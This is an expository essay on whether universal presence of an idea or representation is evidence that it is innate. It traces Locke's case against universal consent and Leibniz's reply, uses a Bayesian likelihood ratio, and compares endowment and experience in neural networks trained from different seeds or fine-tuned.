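# Universal presence as a test for innate structure, in minds and in neural networks

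## What innateness means and what a test of universal presence infers

A feature of a mind is innate if the mind has it before the experience in question and did not learn it. Nativism is the view that minds start with substantial ideas, principles or specialised learning mechanisms, while empiricists hold that experience and general learning abilities are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* recounts the long history of this dispute. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates gets an uneducated slave to work out a geometry problem just by asking him questions, and takes this to show that the knowledge was already in him. Descartes defended innate ideas in the 1640s, John Locke attacked them about half a century later, and Leibniz wrote a detailed reply to Locke in 1704. In the twentieth century, the linguist Noam Chomsky revived nativism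 with his work on how children acquire grammar.

One argument for innate principles is that all people accept certain principles, so they must have been born with them. Locke called this the argument from universal consent and attacked it in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Its more general form is based on universal presence, meaning the occurrence of a trait, idea or representation in every member of a stated population. The population can be humanity or a set of artificial neural networks, since researchers now ask whether networks trained separately end up with the same internal patterns, and if so, why. In both cases, the inference is that if every member has something, it came from their endowment. The strength of that inference depends on what "innate" means and on how likely it was that every member would have learned the thing anyway.

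### What nativists claim

An innate idea would be a concept, such as the concept of identity or of God. An innate principle would be a whole proposition, and Locke's stock example is "whatsoever is, is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004) treats innate concepts and innate knowledge as separate theses. Locke linked them, arguing that nobody can hold that God is to be worshipped without having the ideas of God and of worship, so if those ideas are acquired, the principle is too. The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies the link. The difference matters for testing because people can assent to a principle but not to an idea, which they either have or lack. A survey of assent is therefore direct evidence about principles, but it is evidence about ideas only if Locke was right about the link.

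Nativism, which concerns the initial conditions of mental life, is also distinct from rationalism, which concerns what reason can establish. Locke was partly a rationalist but not a nativist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the nativists whom Chomsky inspired as emphatically anti-rationalist. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence give two examples in their paper *In Defense of Nativism*. The belief that humans have hands could be innate and still need evidence to justify it. The belief that arithmetic is incomplete is justified independently of experience, but hardly anyone would call it innate. In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), however, Margolis and Laurence call their own nativist view "rationalism".

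Margolis and Laurence also argue that the dispute between empiricists and nativists is often misunderstood. Both sides accept that something innate explains why people learn about their surroundings and rocks do not. They disagree about how much is innate and how specialised it is. Empiricists posit a few general-purpose learning systems, while nativists add many more, each for its own domain, such as language or faces. Nativism is therefore compatible with learning, and Margolis and Laurence think of it as a theory of how learning works.

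### Heritable, present at birth, unlearned

Heritability, one of several concepts mistaken for innateness, is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences among its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) points out that all humans have one head, so there is no variation to explain, and heritability cannot be used to determine whether having one head is innate. Nativism in philosophy and cognitive science is a theory of what people have in common, so *Innate Ideas, Nativism*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes it from claims that genes explain why some people are cleverer or more criminal than others.

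Presence at birth is a poor guide to whether a trait is innate. The changes of puberty come more than a decade after birth, yet most people would call them innate. Locke allowed that newborns might have faint ideas of hunger, warmth and pain, but he attributed these to what the child had felt in the womb, which would make them acquired even though they were present at birth. *Innate Ideas, Nativism* accounts for traits that appear late by distinguishing a trait that a creature visibly has at the start from one that it is disposed to develop in normal conditions. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher best known for holding that most concepts are innate, relied on a similarly loose sense of innateness. On the reading in *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025), he required only that the organism's biology fix which basic concepts are possible and which stimuli trigger them, not that genes encode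 a concept directly.

"Unlearned" comes closest to defining "innate", but it is too broad. In 1848 an iron rod went through the head of the railroad worker Phineas Gage, who reportedly developed new personality traits as a result. Those traits were unlearned, but they were not innate. In what follows, "learned" and "innate" will often stand as the two rival explanations of a trait, although some traits, like Gage's, are neither.

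### Three uses of universality

People have put universality to work in three ways that are easy to run together.

Universal presence can serve as a definition of innateness. When the biologist Patrick Bateson listed six meanings that scientists attach to "innate", one was "shared by all members of a species". Under this definition, finding that every human has a trait is the same as finding that it is innate, so no inference is needed. But the definition also counts beliefs that everyone learns as innate, such as the philosopher Stephen Stich's example, the belief that water quenches thirst. The usage persists nonetheless. Paul Griffiths and colleagues gave people without scientific training short descriptions of birdsong and asked whether the song was innate. Participants agreed more when told that the song was typical of the species, regardless of whether outside influences could alter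 its development. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels later put the same questions to a small sample of scientists, who answered much as the laypeople had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports both studies, connects them with Bateson's worry that researchers show a trait is innate in one sense and then assume it is innate in another.

Universal presence can serve as a necessary condition for being innate, so that a single clear absence refutes a claim of innateness. Locke argued this way when he called universal assent the "necessary concomitant" of innate truths and then pointed to children who had never thought of them. Taken strictly, the condition is too strong for traits in general. A person's grey-blue eyes may be innate even though other people's are brown, and the traits of puberty would fail the test in any population that included six-year-olds. The condition is more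 reasonable for principles that nativists themselves attribute to all human minds, provided they specify which minds they mean and at what age.

Finally, universal presence can serve as evidence, making innateness more probable without settling it. Stich suggested that "innate" might mean whatever appears in normal development, and the philosopher André Ariew objected that this confuses evidence for innateness with innateness itself. Chomsky's argument from the properties common to all languages is the best-known modern inference of this type, but universality alone decides little. Geoffrey Sampson's *Linguistic universals as evidence for empiricism* argues from universals of language to the opposite conclusion.

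### How much universality is worth as evidence

Two people can agree that a trait is universal and disagree about what follows because they differ on a second quantity, which is how probable universality would be if the trait were learned. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of two probabilities:

P(universal | innate) / P(universal | learned)

The upright bar means "given that". Bayes' rule then says how far to move: the odds on "innate" after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. (Odds are the probability for, divided by the probability against, so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1.)

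Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that an idea is innate and sets P(universal | innate) at 0.95, slightly below 1 because innate traits sometimes vary or fail to develop. If the idea is like that of fire or the sun, everyone alive has had the experience needed to learn it. Learning would then make it universal nearly as reliably as innateness would, so let P(universal | learned) be 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so finding that the idea is universal provides almost no evidence that it is innate, raising the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.51.

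Now suppose that only P(universal | learned) changes, falling to 0.05 because people's relevant experience varies so much that they would mostly learn different things. The ratio is then 19, and the probability rises to 0.95. A sceptic who started at 0.1 would end up at about 0.68 in this case but would hardly move in the other.

With the same numbers, finding that some people lack the trait lowers an undecided person's probability that it is innate from 0.5 to 0.05 if experience varies, and to about 0.33 if experience is shared. In the shared case, this drop is larger than the rise produced by finding the trait in everyone. A nativist who counts universality as evidence for innateness must count a failure of universality as evidence against it. The necessary condition and the definition are extreme cases of the same calculation. Making universality necessary for innateness sets P(universal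 | innate) to 1, so one person without the trait brings the probability of innateness to zero. Defining innateness as universality also sets P(universal | learned) to 0, which Stich's thirst example rules out.

Most of the effort therefore goes into estimating the denominator, the probability that learning alone would produce a universal trait, which in real cases is seldom clearly high or clearly low. Frank Keil found that young children first judge who is an uncle by resemblance to other uncles, then at around four grasp the whole system of kinship terms at once. This happens at about the same age even though the kinship systems they are learning differ widely, which makes it less likely that learning alone would produce so uniform a result. But all these children grew up among relatives and heard words for them, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that this shared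 experience could not have produced the result.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its output. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values and the last gives a score to each possible label.

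A network's architecture is its number of layers, the connections between its units, and the function each unit applies. An architecture can build in quite specific assumptions. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so whatever it can detect in one corner it can detect in any other. Yann LeCun showed in 1989 that a network with this structure learned to recognise handwritten digits more accurately than a simpler one without it.

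Before training, the weights need starting values, and a program normally draws these initial weights at random. The random seed is the number that fixes such random choices, including the order in which the data will arrive. Training then needs examples (the training data) and a formula that scores how bad the network's outputs are (the objective). The learning rule, in most cases a version of gradient descent, works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the score better or worse, and nudges the weight accordingly:

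new weight = old weight − step size × (change in the score per unit change in the weight)

After many thousands of such steps, the network performs the task, and its middle layers respond to inputs in an organised way. The pattern of activity that an input produces in those layers is the network's internal representation of that input. Programmers specify the inputs and how to score the outputs, but usually leave the representation to training, so it is worth asking whether two networks arrive at the same one.

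### What counts as a network's endowment

On the definition used so far, a network's endowment is its architecture, learning rule and initial weights, and its experience is the training data. The objective does not clearly belong to either, because its formula is set before training starts but the correct answers used to score the network's outputs usually come with the data. It is therefore best treated as a separate possible source of a representation.

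Gary Marcus, a psychologist on the nativist side, gave a similar breakdown in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treated cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no innate formats or knowledge, and only minimal innate algorithms. It would still need some algorithm, because every learner has to generalise from its examples, and whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well is its inductive bias. Marcus's test case was the family of game-playing programs that includes AlphaZero, whose makers at the company DeepMind described an earlier member as starting "*tabula rasa*". He listed what the programmers had built in: the rules, the structure of the board, convolutional layers, and a procedure for searching through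 possible moves and replies. They also gave the version that learned only Go a way of exploiting the board's symmetries, which they left out for chess. His further claim that this machinery explains the programs' strength is open to doubt, since he only surmised that a less structured system would have failed at Go. But the inventory is sound, and it is longer than the phrase "blank slate" suggests.

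He later complained, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), that machine-learning researchers draw an arbitrary line, readily building in the number of layers, the objective and the input encoding but expecting the network to learn nearly everything else. *Language acquisition* (2023), which compares how children and language models pick up grammar, suggests reading Chomsky's innate Universal Grammar as an inductive bias in a model's architecture and learning dynamics that would push different models along the same path. Different models might instead follow the same path because of some property of the training text, such as how often each sentence structure occurs.

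The same likelihood ratio applies to networks. Ten networks that differ only in their random seed have different initial weights and see the data in a different order, but they share an architecture, learning rule, objective and dataset. If one representation turns up in all ten, it did not depend on a lucky draw of starting weights. But because all ten had the same experience, as in the fire-and-sun case, their agreement gives almost no reason to attribute the representation to the architecture rather than the data. An experimenter can address this by training more networks on different data, which nobody can do with human childhoods.

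Developers commonly train a model once on a very large body of data and then train it further for a particular purpose, a step known as fine-tuning. The pretrained weights are the starting point for fine-tuning, so they are part of the endowment relative to that stage, even though they are a record of experience relative to the original training. Whether a representation in such a model counts as innate therefore depends on which stage of training is treated as experience, a complication with no exact counterpart in Locke's time.

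Biology offers a partial parallel. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz argued that such a trait carries information about the environment that the individual never gathered. He saw natural selection as a kind of trial-and-error learning that put this information into the genome. Innate structure in humans has a similar history, but selection altered the genes that build a brain, whereas pretraining adjusts the same weights that fine-tuning later adjusts. The damaged camera that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain Kant may be a closer parallel. After an accident damages the camera, part of every later photograph is blurred, and the blur comes from the camera just as it would if the camera had been made that way.

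The choice of models therefore matters in a test of universal presence. Ten models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may all contain a representation because they inherited it from one training run, in which case it was acquired only once. Only agreement among models that were each trained from their own random weights can show that the representation does not depend on the accidents of a single run.

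## Locke's case against the argument from universal consent

Nativists offered universal consent as proof that some principles are innate. Locke agreed that innate principles would have everyone's consent, but he argued that no principle does, and therefore that none are innate.

In *Locke's Polemic against Nativism* (2007), a chapter in Newman's *The Cambridge companion to Locke's Essay*, Samuel Rickless identifies the people Locke was answering. Lord Herbert of Cherbury had called universal consent the final test of truth in 1624. Edward Stillingfleet, later bishop of Worcester, argued in 1662 that a universal effect needs a universal cause, so if all people believe in God, nature must have implanted the belief. He noted that Epicureans and Stoics in one of Cicero's dialogues had argued similarly. Most scholars in Locke's circle thought God had written certain axioms into the mind, and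 that science and morality rested on them.

Locke thought the doctrine of innate principles gave teachers too much power. He wrote that once people believe some principles are innate and must not be questioned, whoever decides which principles those are can govern the believers. *Innate Ideas*, a university lecture on the *Essay*, connects this worry with the English civil wars, in which rival religious parties each claimed direct illumination from God.

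Locke's attack takes up Book I of the *Essay*. Scholars usually follow the editions that count the Introduction as chapter i. In those editions, chapter ii is *No Innate Speculative Principles*, chapter iii is *No Innate Practical Principles*, and chapter iv, *Other considerations concerning Innate Principles*, is mostly about ideas. The 1894 edition leaves the Introduction unnumbered, so it numbers the same chapters i to iii. "Speculative" principles are theoretical ones, such as "whatsoever is, is", and "practical" principles are moral rules.

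### Agreement can have other causes

Rickless sets out the nativists' argument in two premises:

1. There are principles to which every human assents.
2. If every human assents to a principle, it is innate.

It follows that there are innate principles. The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise, and Locke rejected both.

Locke argues against premise 2 that universal agreement on certain truths would not prove them innate if people could have come to agree in some other way. Everyone has the ideas of fire, the sun, heat and number, and nobody takes this as proof that those ideas are innate. He imagined a colony of young children on an island without fire. They would have no idea of fire and no name for it, however familiar it was to the rest of the world.

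Locke also had to explain what else could cause agreement. For speculative principles, he proposed self-evidence. Anyone who understands "white is not black" sees at once that the two ideas differ and must assent, whether or not anything was written on the mind beforehand. For moral principles, he proposed teaching and self-interest. Adults teach children doctrines before the children are old enough to remember it. When the children grow up, they find nothing older in their minds and cannot recall learning these doctrines, so they conclude that God or nature put them there. People also praise rules such as keeping promises because they benefit when others follow them. Samuel Parker, an Oxford don, had suggested in 1666 that people agree that a whole is greater than its parts because every visible object is an example of it.

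This objection is sound, but it shows only that universal consent does not prove innateness. There may still be innate principles, and consent may still be some evidence for them. In terms of the likelihood ratio, Locke was arguing that P(universal | learned) is high. Stillingfleet had claimed the opposite, that without an innate source "no sufficient account can be given" of so universal a consent. Locke could win only by making his alternative causes convincing, and at this point in chapter ii he says only that he presumes it can be done.

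### The missing consent

Locke then went on the offensive. He called the argument from universal consent a demonstration that there are no innate principles, since there are none to which all mankind assents. His examples were the two maxims that he thought had the best claim to be innate: "whatsoever is, is" and the principle that nothing can both be and not be. Children and "idiots", his word for people with severe intellectual disabilities, "have not the least apprehension or thought of them". The argument runs:

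1. If a principle is innate, every human assents to it.
2. Some humans do not assent to these maxims.
3. So these maxims are not innate.

Locke's argument is also valid, but its first premise is the converse of the one the nativists used. They said that whatever has universal assent is innate, whereas Locke needed the claim that whatever is innate has universal assent. If he had used their premise, his argument would have been invalid, like "all dogs are mammals, and this is not a dog, so it is not a mammal." Some commentators have accused him of this kind of fallacy. Rickless defends him because Locke stated the converse himself and said that he and the defenders of innate principles agreed on it.

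Locke's argument is less rigorous when he extends it from these two maxims to all speculative principles. He reasoned that if even these two are not innate, no others have a better claim to be. This reasoning works only against opponents who accept that these two are the best candidates.

In *The Empiricist Case Against Nativism*, Peter Carruthers argues that the premise that every human would assent can hold only for normal humans, since having ten toes is innate in our species even though some babies are born with nine or eleven. The people Locke called idiots then no longer count as evidence against it. Children still do, because being a child is not abnormal, and so do the many adults who, according to Locke, had never heard or thought of the maxims. Locke estimated that these adults made up half of mankind or more, but he did not explain how he reached that figure.

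### Nothing in the mind unperceived

Why should an innate principle have everyone's assent at all? A nativist could say that the principle is in the child's mind but that the child has not noticed it yet. Locke ruled this out with what Carruthers calls the principle of mental transparency, according to which nothing can be in a mind that the mind does not perceive. To imprint a truth on the mind, Locke held, just is to make the mind perceive it. With this in place, he could derive his premise:

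1. An innate principle is in every human mind.
2. Whatever is in a mind, that mind perceives.
3. Innate principles are self-evident, so anyone who perceives one assents to it.
4. So every human assents to every innate principle.

Locke's opponents, who wanted innate principles to serve as the foundations of knowledge, agreed with him on steps 1 and 3. They did not accept the transparency premise in step 2, and without it, children's ignorance of a principle does not show that the principle isn't innate.

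Taken literally, the transparency premise is also too strong. Carruthers gives the example of someone who knows their mother's birthday, cannot bring it to mind, and remembers it an hour later. If the premise were true, this person would have lost the knowledge and then regained it without learning anything. But Locke had a weaker version that is consistent with the example. In a passage added to the second edition, he wrote that an idea in the mind is either one we are perceiving now or one we perceived before and can revive by memory. The birthday meets this condition because the person once knew it, but an innate principle that a child has never thought of does not.

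The weaker version implies only that everyone has assented to each innate principle at some time, so Locke needed examples of people who had never assented to the maxims, rather than people who had merely forgotten them. Young children and adults who had never considered the maxims would still qualify, if he was right that they had never assented.

Locke also argued that if innate ideas were stored in memory, they would feel remembered when they first came to mind, because remembering includes an awareness of having had the idea before. As a test, he asked to meet anyone to whom an innate idea had come in this way. He drew a comparison with a man he had talked with, who had lost his sight to smallpox as a child and had no more notion of colours than someone born blind. If such a man regained his sight, Locke said, colours would be new to him, so the ideas of them had not been in his mind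 while he was blind.

This test works against nativists who, like Plato, think innate ideas are memories. But it assumes that an idea can be in the mind without being perceived only if it is a memory, which is what other nativists dispute. De Rosa (2004), in *Locke's Essay, Book I*, argues that Locke's arguments beg the question against Descartes and Leibniz unless he defends his principle of awareness.

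Locke's own account of memory makes his argument harder to defend. Later in the *Essay*, he says that ideas in memory are "actually no where", and that to have them is only to have the power to revive them. Rickless points out that if the power to revive an idea is enough for it to be "in the mind", a nativist can ask why the power to produce an idea for the first time is not. Locke could reply that the power to revive an idea comes from having had it before, but this difference in origin does not show that a power to produce new ideas is impossible.

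### The nativists' retreats

Nativists could weaken their claim to account for children who don't know the supposedly innate ideas and principles. Stillingfleet held that people come to the idea of God through the free use of reason, and others said that all people assent to innate principles in general "when they come to the use of reason". Locke replied that this could mean one of two things.

It might mean that people discover the principles by reasoning. But people discover the theorems of geometry by reasoning too, so the theorems would be just as innate as the axioms. Locke expected his opponents to find this absurd, but many did not. If reason can derive the theorems from innate axioms without help from the senses, counting the theorems as innate too is natural. Henry More, one of the Cambridge Platonists, had already included a theorem about the angles of a triangle in his list of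 truths natural to the soul. Locke also objected that nobody should need reason to discover what is already in the mind, since they would then both know it and not know it, but this objection again assumes transparency.

The phrase might instead mean that people assent to the principles at the age when they begin to reason. Locke denied this because children reason about many things long before they think of the principles, and some adults never think of them. Even if it were true, he added, the timing would not show that the principles are innate, any more than it would if people first assented to them when they learned to speak. He was right that timing alone is not proof. But Carruthers objects that Locke argues against only one proposed age, and not against the general idea that some knowledge might be innately determined to appear at a certain stage of growth, as pubic hair is.

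Other nativists relied on how quickly people assent. Benjamin Whichcote, the founder of Cambridge Platonism, described innate truths as known to be true as soon as anyone proposes them, and More used the same test. This is a better claim than the one about the age of reason, because it allows for people who have never heard the maxims or do not yet understand the words. Locke replied that this test would make far too many propositions innate. People assent just as quickly to "one and two are equal to three", "white is not black" and "a square is not a circle". Any two distinct ideas yield a proposition denying that one is the other, so a person with only 1,000 ideas could form 499,500 of them. Quick assent is also no sure mark of innateness because "white is not black" passes the test but cannot be innate, since we get the ideas of white and black through our eyes.

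Locke gives the example of a man born blind with cataracts that a surgeon will remove tomorrow. Once he can see, he will certainly agree that the sun is bright and that saffron is yellow. Nobody would conclude from this that he had the ideas of the sun and of yellow all along.

This is a reductio, an argument that draws an unacceptable consequence from the opponent's claim, and it fails against anyone willing to accept the consequence. Descartes at times accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in one late work he defended the view that all ideas are innate. A less extreme nativist could add a condition, for example that an innate principle must contain an idea the senses could not have supplied. Henry More argued that ideas of relations, such as likeness, are of this kind. But the nativist would then be using the added condition, not universal assent, to distinguish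 innate principles from the rest.

Locke went further and claimed that assent on first hearing counts against innateness, because people would not need to hear an innate truth before knowing it. This argument is weaker because it holds only if innate truths must be known from the start, so it again depends on transparency.

The nativists' last defense was that the capacity to know and assent to the principles is innate. Locke agreed that everyone has this capacity, but everyone also has the capacity to know every truth they ever learn, and many they never learn, so all of those truths would be innate too. Nobody had ever denied that minds can know things, so the nativists would be using a different word for what everyone already believed.

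### False or trivial

These replies leave nativists with a dilemma. If they mean that everyone perceives and accepts certain principles, the claim is false, because children do not. If they mean that everyone could come to accept them, the claim is true but trivial, and an empiricist can accept it.

The dilemma leaves out an option between these two, which is that people are born with a tendency to develop certain ideas. Thomas Hobbes had objected to Descartes that people in dreamless sleep have no ideas, so no idea can be innate. Descartes replied that he meant only that we have in ourselves the faculty of summoning up the idea. In a later work he compared this to the way gout is innate in certain families, whose babies do not have gout in the womb but are born with a tendency to develop it. That tendency is more than the mere possibility of getting gout, since other families lack it. Henry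 More similarly compared an idea waking in the mind to a whole song coming back to someone who hears its first two or three words. Leibniz's later reply to Locke also relied on such dispositions.

Rickless calls the belief in innate principles that are consciously present "occurrent nativism", and the belief in innate tendencies "dispositional nativism". He finds that Descartes, Stillingfleet and More were all dispositional nativists. Stillingfleet expressly denied that the soul has an inborn idea of God in the ordinary sense. So Locke's strongest arguments count against occurrent nativism, which his best-known opponents did not hold. Several of them did use the argument from universal consent, however, and Locke was right to reject it.

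Locke also replied to dispositional nativists that a principle someone may go through life without noticing does nothing to guide them, so God would have had no reason to put it in the mind. Rickless thinks this reply shifts the burden of proof onto the dispositional nativist. It may well have done so in 1690, when both sides agreed that God had designed the mind for a purpose. It has no force against a nativist who thinks innate structure has some other origin, or who thinks it can shape people's thinking without their noticing.

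The dilemma still requires nativists to explain how a disposition to form a particular belief differs from the general ability to learn it. Carruthers proposes that a belief is innate if the experience that prompted it was too limited for anyone to have learned the belief from it. This makes the middle option a substantial claim, but we cannot tell whether a belief meets the condition by counting how many people hold it, because that depends on what their experience contained.

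### Children, morals and the idea of God

Locke also argued that innate principles should be clearest in the people whom education and custom have influenced least. But he said that these people, among them children, "idiots", "savages" and the illiterate, know least about general maxims. A small child knows that its nurse is not the cat, and that the sugar it cries for is not the mustard it refuses, long before it could understand that nothing can both be and not be. He admitted that the thoughts of infants are unknown to us, so he rested this part of the case on children old enough to show in words and actions that they know other things.

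The inference is valid if innate principles are complete at birth and experience can only obscure them. If they need time or experience to develop, adults should show them more clearly than children, as with the traits of puberty.

Locke's argument is stronger against nativists who blamed custom for the lack of agreement. They said everyone starts with the same moral principles but a bad education can wear them away. Locke replied in chapter iii that if this is true, it "quite takes away the argument of universal consent", because nativists cannot cite everyone's agreement as evidence and also explain why so many people disagree. He suspected they would end up counting only the agreement of people with "right reason", meaning themselves. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a nativist who thinks custom often erases innate principles has to lower P(universal | innate), which makes universality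 weaker evidence for innateness and disagreement weaker evidence against it.

Locke's main evidence against innate practical principles was moral disagreement. He noted that robbers keep faith with each other because their gang would otherwise fall apart, yet they rob the next honest man they meet. The Greeks and Romans left unwanted infants outdoors to die, without shame. He also collected reports from travel books of peoples who buried children alive, killed their aged parents or ate their enemies. He granted that people often break rules they know. But he argued that no nation could calmly and openly allow its members to break an innate moral rule, because the rule would be a law from God and people would be certain of being punished for breaking it.

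Besides disagreement, this argument requires the assumption that an innate rule would come with conscious knowledge of God, law and punishment, which a dispositional nativist would deny. A tendency to protect one's children could be innate and still give way to hunger or custom. Locke accepted that some tendencies are innate. He said that nature has given everyone a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, and that we can observe these "in all persons and all ages". But he classed them as appetites, and he was arguing against innate knowledge of truths.

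Locke argued separately that moral rules cannot be innate because it is always reasonable to ask for a reason for them. Asked why people should keep their promises, a Christian will answer that God requires it, a follower of Hobbes that the state will punish those who do not, and an ancient philosopher that breaking them is dishonourable. But nobody asks why a thing cannot both be and not be. Rickless objects that this argument conflicts with Locke's belief that morality could be a demonstrative science like mathematics, since such a science must start from self-evident axioms. If some of those axioms are moral, not every moral principle needs a further reason.

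Locke also complained that nobody had listed the innate practical principles. He then learned that Herbert had, and examined Herbert's list. Its five principles were that there is a supreme God, that people should worship him, that virtue joined with piety is the best worship, that people should repent of their sins, and that there are rewards and punishments after death. Locke answered that whole nations doubt some of these, and that other principles, such as "do as thou wouldst be done unto", had as good a claim to be on the list.

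Locke thought the idea of God was the most likely of all ideas to be innate, so if it was not, it was unlikely that any other was. He cited travellers' reports of nations with no notion of God, at Soldania Bay in southern Africa, in Brazil and in the Caribbean, and missionaries' reports that the educated ruling class of China were atheists. He added that people who shared a name for God often meant quite different things by it, so the shared name would show at most that God had imprinted the name and not the idea.

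Locke's evidence about other peoples is poor because it came second-hand from visitors who may not have understood them. One of his sources, a missionary in Paraguay, reported that a people had no word for God or for the soul, but lacking a word does not prove that they lacked the idea. Modern surveys of moral and religious diversity are a better guide. Locke's case did not depend entirely on these reports, however, because he had already argued that even universal belief in God would not prove the idea innate. He thought that any reasonable person who looked at the works of creation could infer a creator and would then tell others.

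### The appeal to simplicity

Locke opened chapter ii by saying that, to refute innate principles, it would be enough to show how people can get all their knowledge through their natural faculties. He thought it as unreasonable to call truths innate if our faculties can discover them as to call ideas of colour innate in a creature with eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that both sides accept that people learn some things from experience, and nativists add innate ideas and principles to this. If experience alone can account for all knowledge, the addition is unnecessary. On this view, Book I is almost incidental, and the main argument against nativism is the theory of knowledge in the rest of the *Essay*.

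Carruthers thinks that Locke's argument here is strong, and adds a further reason to favour his view. A nativist who says that some of our knowledge is innate still has to explain how it came to be innate, whereas we already know roughly how perception supplies knowledge. So if the two theories explain our knowledge equally well, Locke's is preferable. Nativists can now appeal to natural selection to explain how knowledge came to be innate, so their disadvantage is smaller than it was in 1690.

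The condition that both theories explain our knowledge equally well is hard to meet. Locke held that we form general ideas by noticing what several experiences have in common. Carruthers imagines someone who sees cards with coloured shapes, hears which of them are "grinks", and has to work out what a grink is. To notice that all the grinks are, say, red or four-sided, the person must already be able to pick out red or four-sided things, so Locke's account seems to presuppose some of the concepts it is meant to explain. Locke could reply that the noticing is unconscious, but Carruthers suspects that this would reintroduce innate concepts.

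The two sides also disagreed about what needed explaining. Descartes thought we know for certain that matter cannot think. Locke denied that we know this, so he saw no need to explain how we could have learned it. Much of the apparent simplicity of his theory comes from such denials, and each needs its own defence.

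## Leibniz's reply: innate dispositions that need not be noticed

Leibniz agreed with Locke that universal consent does not prove a principle innate, but he defended innate principles on other grounds. His *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which Jonathan Bennett put into plainer modern English in 2005, is a dialogue in which Philalethes speaks for Locke and Theophilus for Leibniz. Bennett explains in *Leibniz's New Essays* that Leibniz had hoped to draw a reply from Locke, but Locke's death in 1704 ended that hope. The book was published in 1765, long after Leibniz had also died.

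### A sign but not a proof

Theophilus says that general acceptance of a principle is "a sign that it is innate, but not a proof that it is". A practice that isn't innate can become nearly universal by spreading from person to person. Leibniz's example is smoking tobacco, which almost every nation had taken up in less than a century. Opinions can spread in the same way, and some able people thought that belief in God had done so.

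Leibniz still thought that widespread agreement was some evidence of innateness. There were reports of nations that feared invisible powers but seemed to have learned nothing from other societies. If the reports were right, these nations had not picked up the fear from others, the way people picked up smoking tobacco. This is the right sort of evidence to look for, because it makes it less likely that the fear spread by contact. But people who had never met could also have drawn the same conclusion from the same world, and Leibniz himself says that the wonders of the universe made people think of a higher power. So the likelihood ratio in favor of innateness is probably above 1, but not by much.

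### Necessity as a rival test

To prove a principle innate, Leibniz wanted to show that its certainty comes only from within the mind. He argued that the senses give us only instances. The Greeks, the Romans and every other nation had always seen day and night follow each other within twenty-four hours. If they had all concluded that this happens everywhere, they would have been wrong, because it does not happen near the North Pole. The example shows how a belief could have universal consent and be both learned and false.

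In mathematics, by contrast, a proof can show that exceptions are impossible. Bennett's example is that the square of any even number is divisible by 4. Checking the squares of 2, 4, 6 and so on (4, 16, 36) will never turn up an exception, but it can't show that there couldn't be one. A short proof can. Any even number is 2k for some whole number k, and (2k)² = 4k², which is 4 times a whole number.

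Leibniz's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. We know that some truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise.
2. The senses supply only instances, and no number of instances shows that something must be so.
3. So the proof of a necessary truth comes from the mind itself.
4. Truths that the mind can prove from its own resources are innate in it.

This test depends on how people can prove a truth, not on how many accept it, so it does not require a survey. It also lets Leibniz answer Locke's complaint that if quick assent were a sign of innateness, countless trivial propositions would be innate. "A square is not a circle" might count as innate because Leibniz thought the mind supplies both ideas, but "the sweet is not the bitter" does not, because the tastes come from the senses. He accepted that all of arithmetic and geometry would be innate, at least as knowledge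 we could find in ourselves with enough attention.

Empiricists can resist the argument at its first or fourth step. Some later empiricists rejected or weakened the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the twentieth-century logical positivists took necessary truths to be about the structure of our concepts or language, while W. V. O. Quine held that even 2 + 2 = 4 ultimately rests on sensory evidence. Locke would have rejected the fourth step. As Bennett points out, he agreed that we learn necessary truths by looking inward, but he thought that we see there how our ideas are connected, not a truth already written out. The ideas themselves could have come from experience.

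The fourth step is the weaker of the two, because it moves from how we justify a truth to how we came to know it. A mind with acquired ideas and a general ability to reason could pass Leibniz's test. *Locke and Leibniz* (1991), a dissertation on the debate, similarly traces much of the disagreement to the two men asking different questions. Locke wanted to explain how people come to grasp truths, while Leibniz was concerned with the structure of truth itself.

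Necessity also can't establish everything Leibniz considered innate. He included some instincts, such as the pursuit of joy, parents' love for their children and the loathing of incest, which we feel rather than prove. To defend these he returned to agreement, so much of his case in morals rests on a sign of innateness rather than a proof. He argued that most people condemn most cruel customs most of the time, and that natural feeling must be part of the reason. He admitted that instincts are harder than necessary truths to tell apart from customs, but thought it could usually be done.

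### Knowledge that nobody notices

Locke's other objection was that children have never thought of the supposedly innate maxims. To answer it, Leibniz had to deny that a mind perceives everything in it.

Leibniz began with memory, since Locke already accepted that it holds ideas we once perceived and are not thinking of now. If we can have acquired knowledge without noticing it, Leibniz asked, why couldn't we also have innate knowledge without noticing it? Locke then has to explain why only acquired knowledge can go unnoticed, although the argument doesn't show that we have any innate knowledge.

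Leibniz also argued that we have perceptions too faint or too constant to notice. People who live beside a mill stop noticing its sound. If someone points out a noise just after it happens, we can realise that we heard it. His favourite example was the roar of the sea, which is made up of the sounds of many waves. We could not pick out any one of them, but he thought we must perceive each a little, since "a hundred thousand *nothings* can't make *something*!"

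Leibniz's example of the noise that we notice a moment late is more convincing than his example of the waves, because we seem to recover a perception that we had missed. With the waves, each one may move the eardrum slightly without producing any perception until the combined movement passes some threshold. Both examples count against Locke's claim that nothing is in the mind unperceived, but they involve perceptions of things outside us, so they are not evidence that the mind contains unperceived principles.

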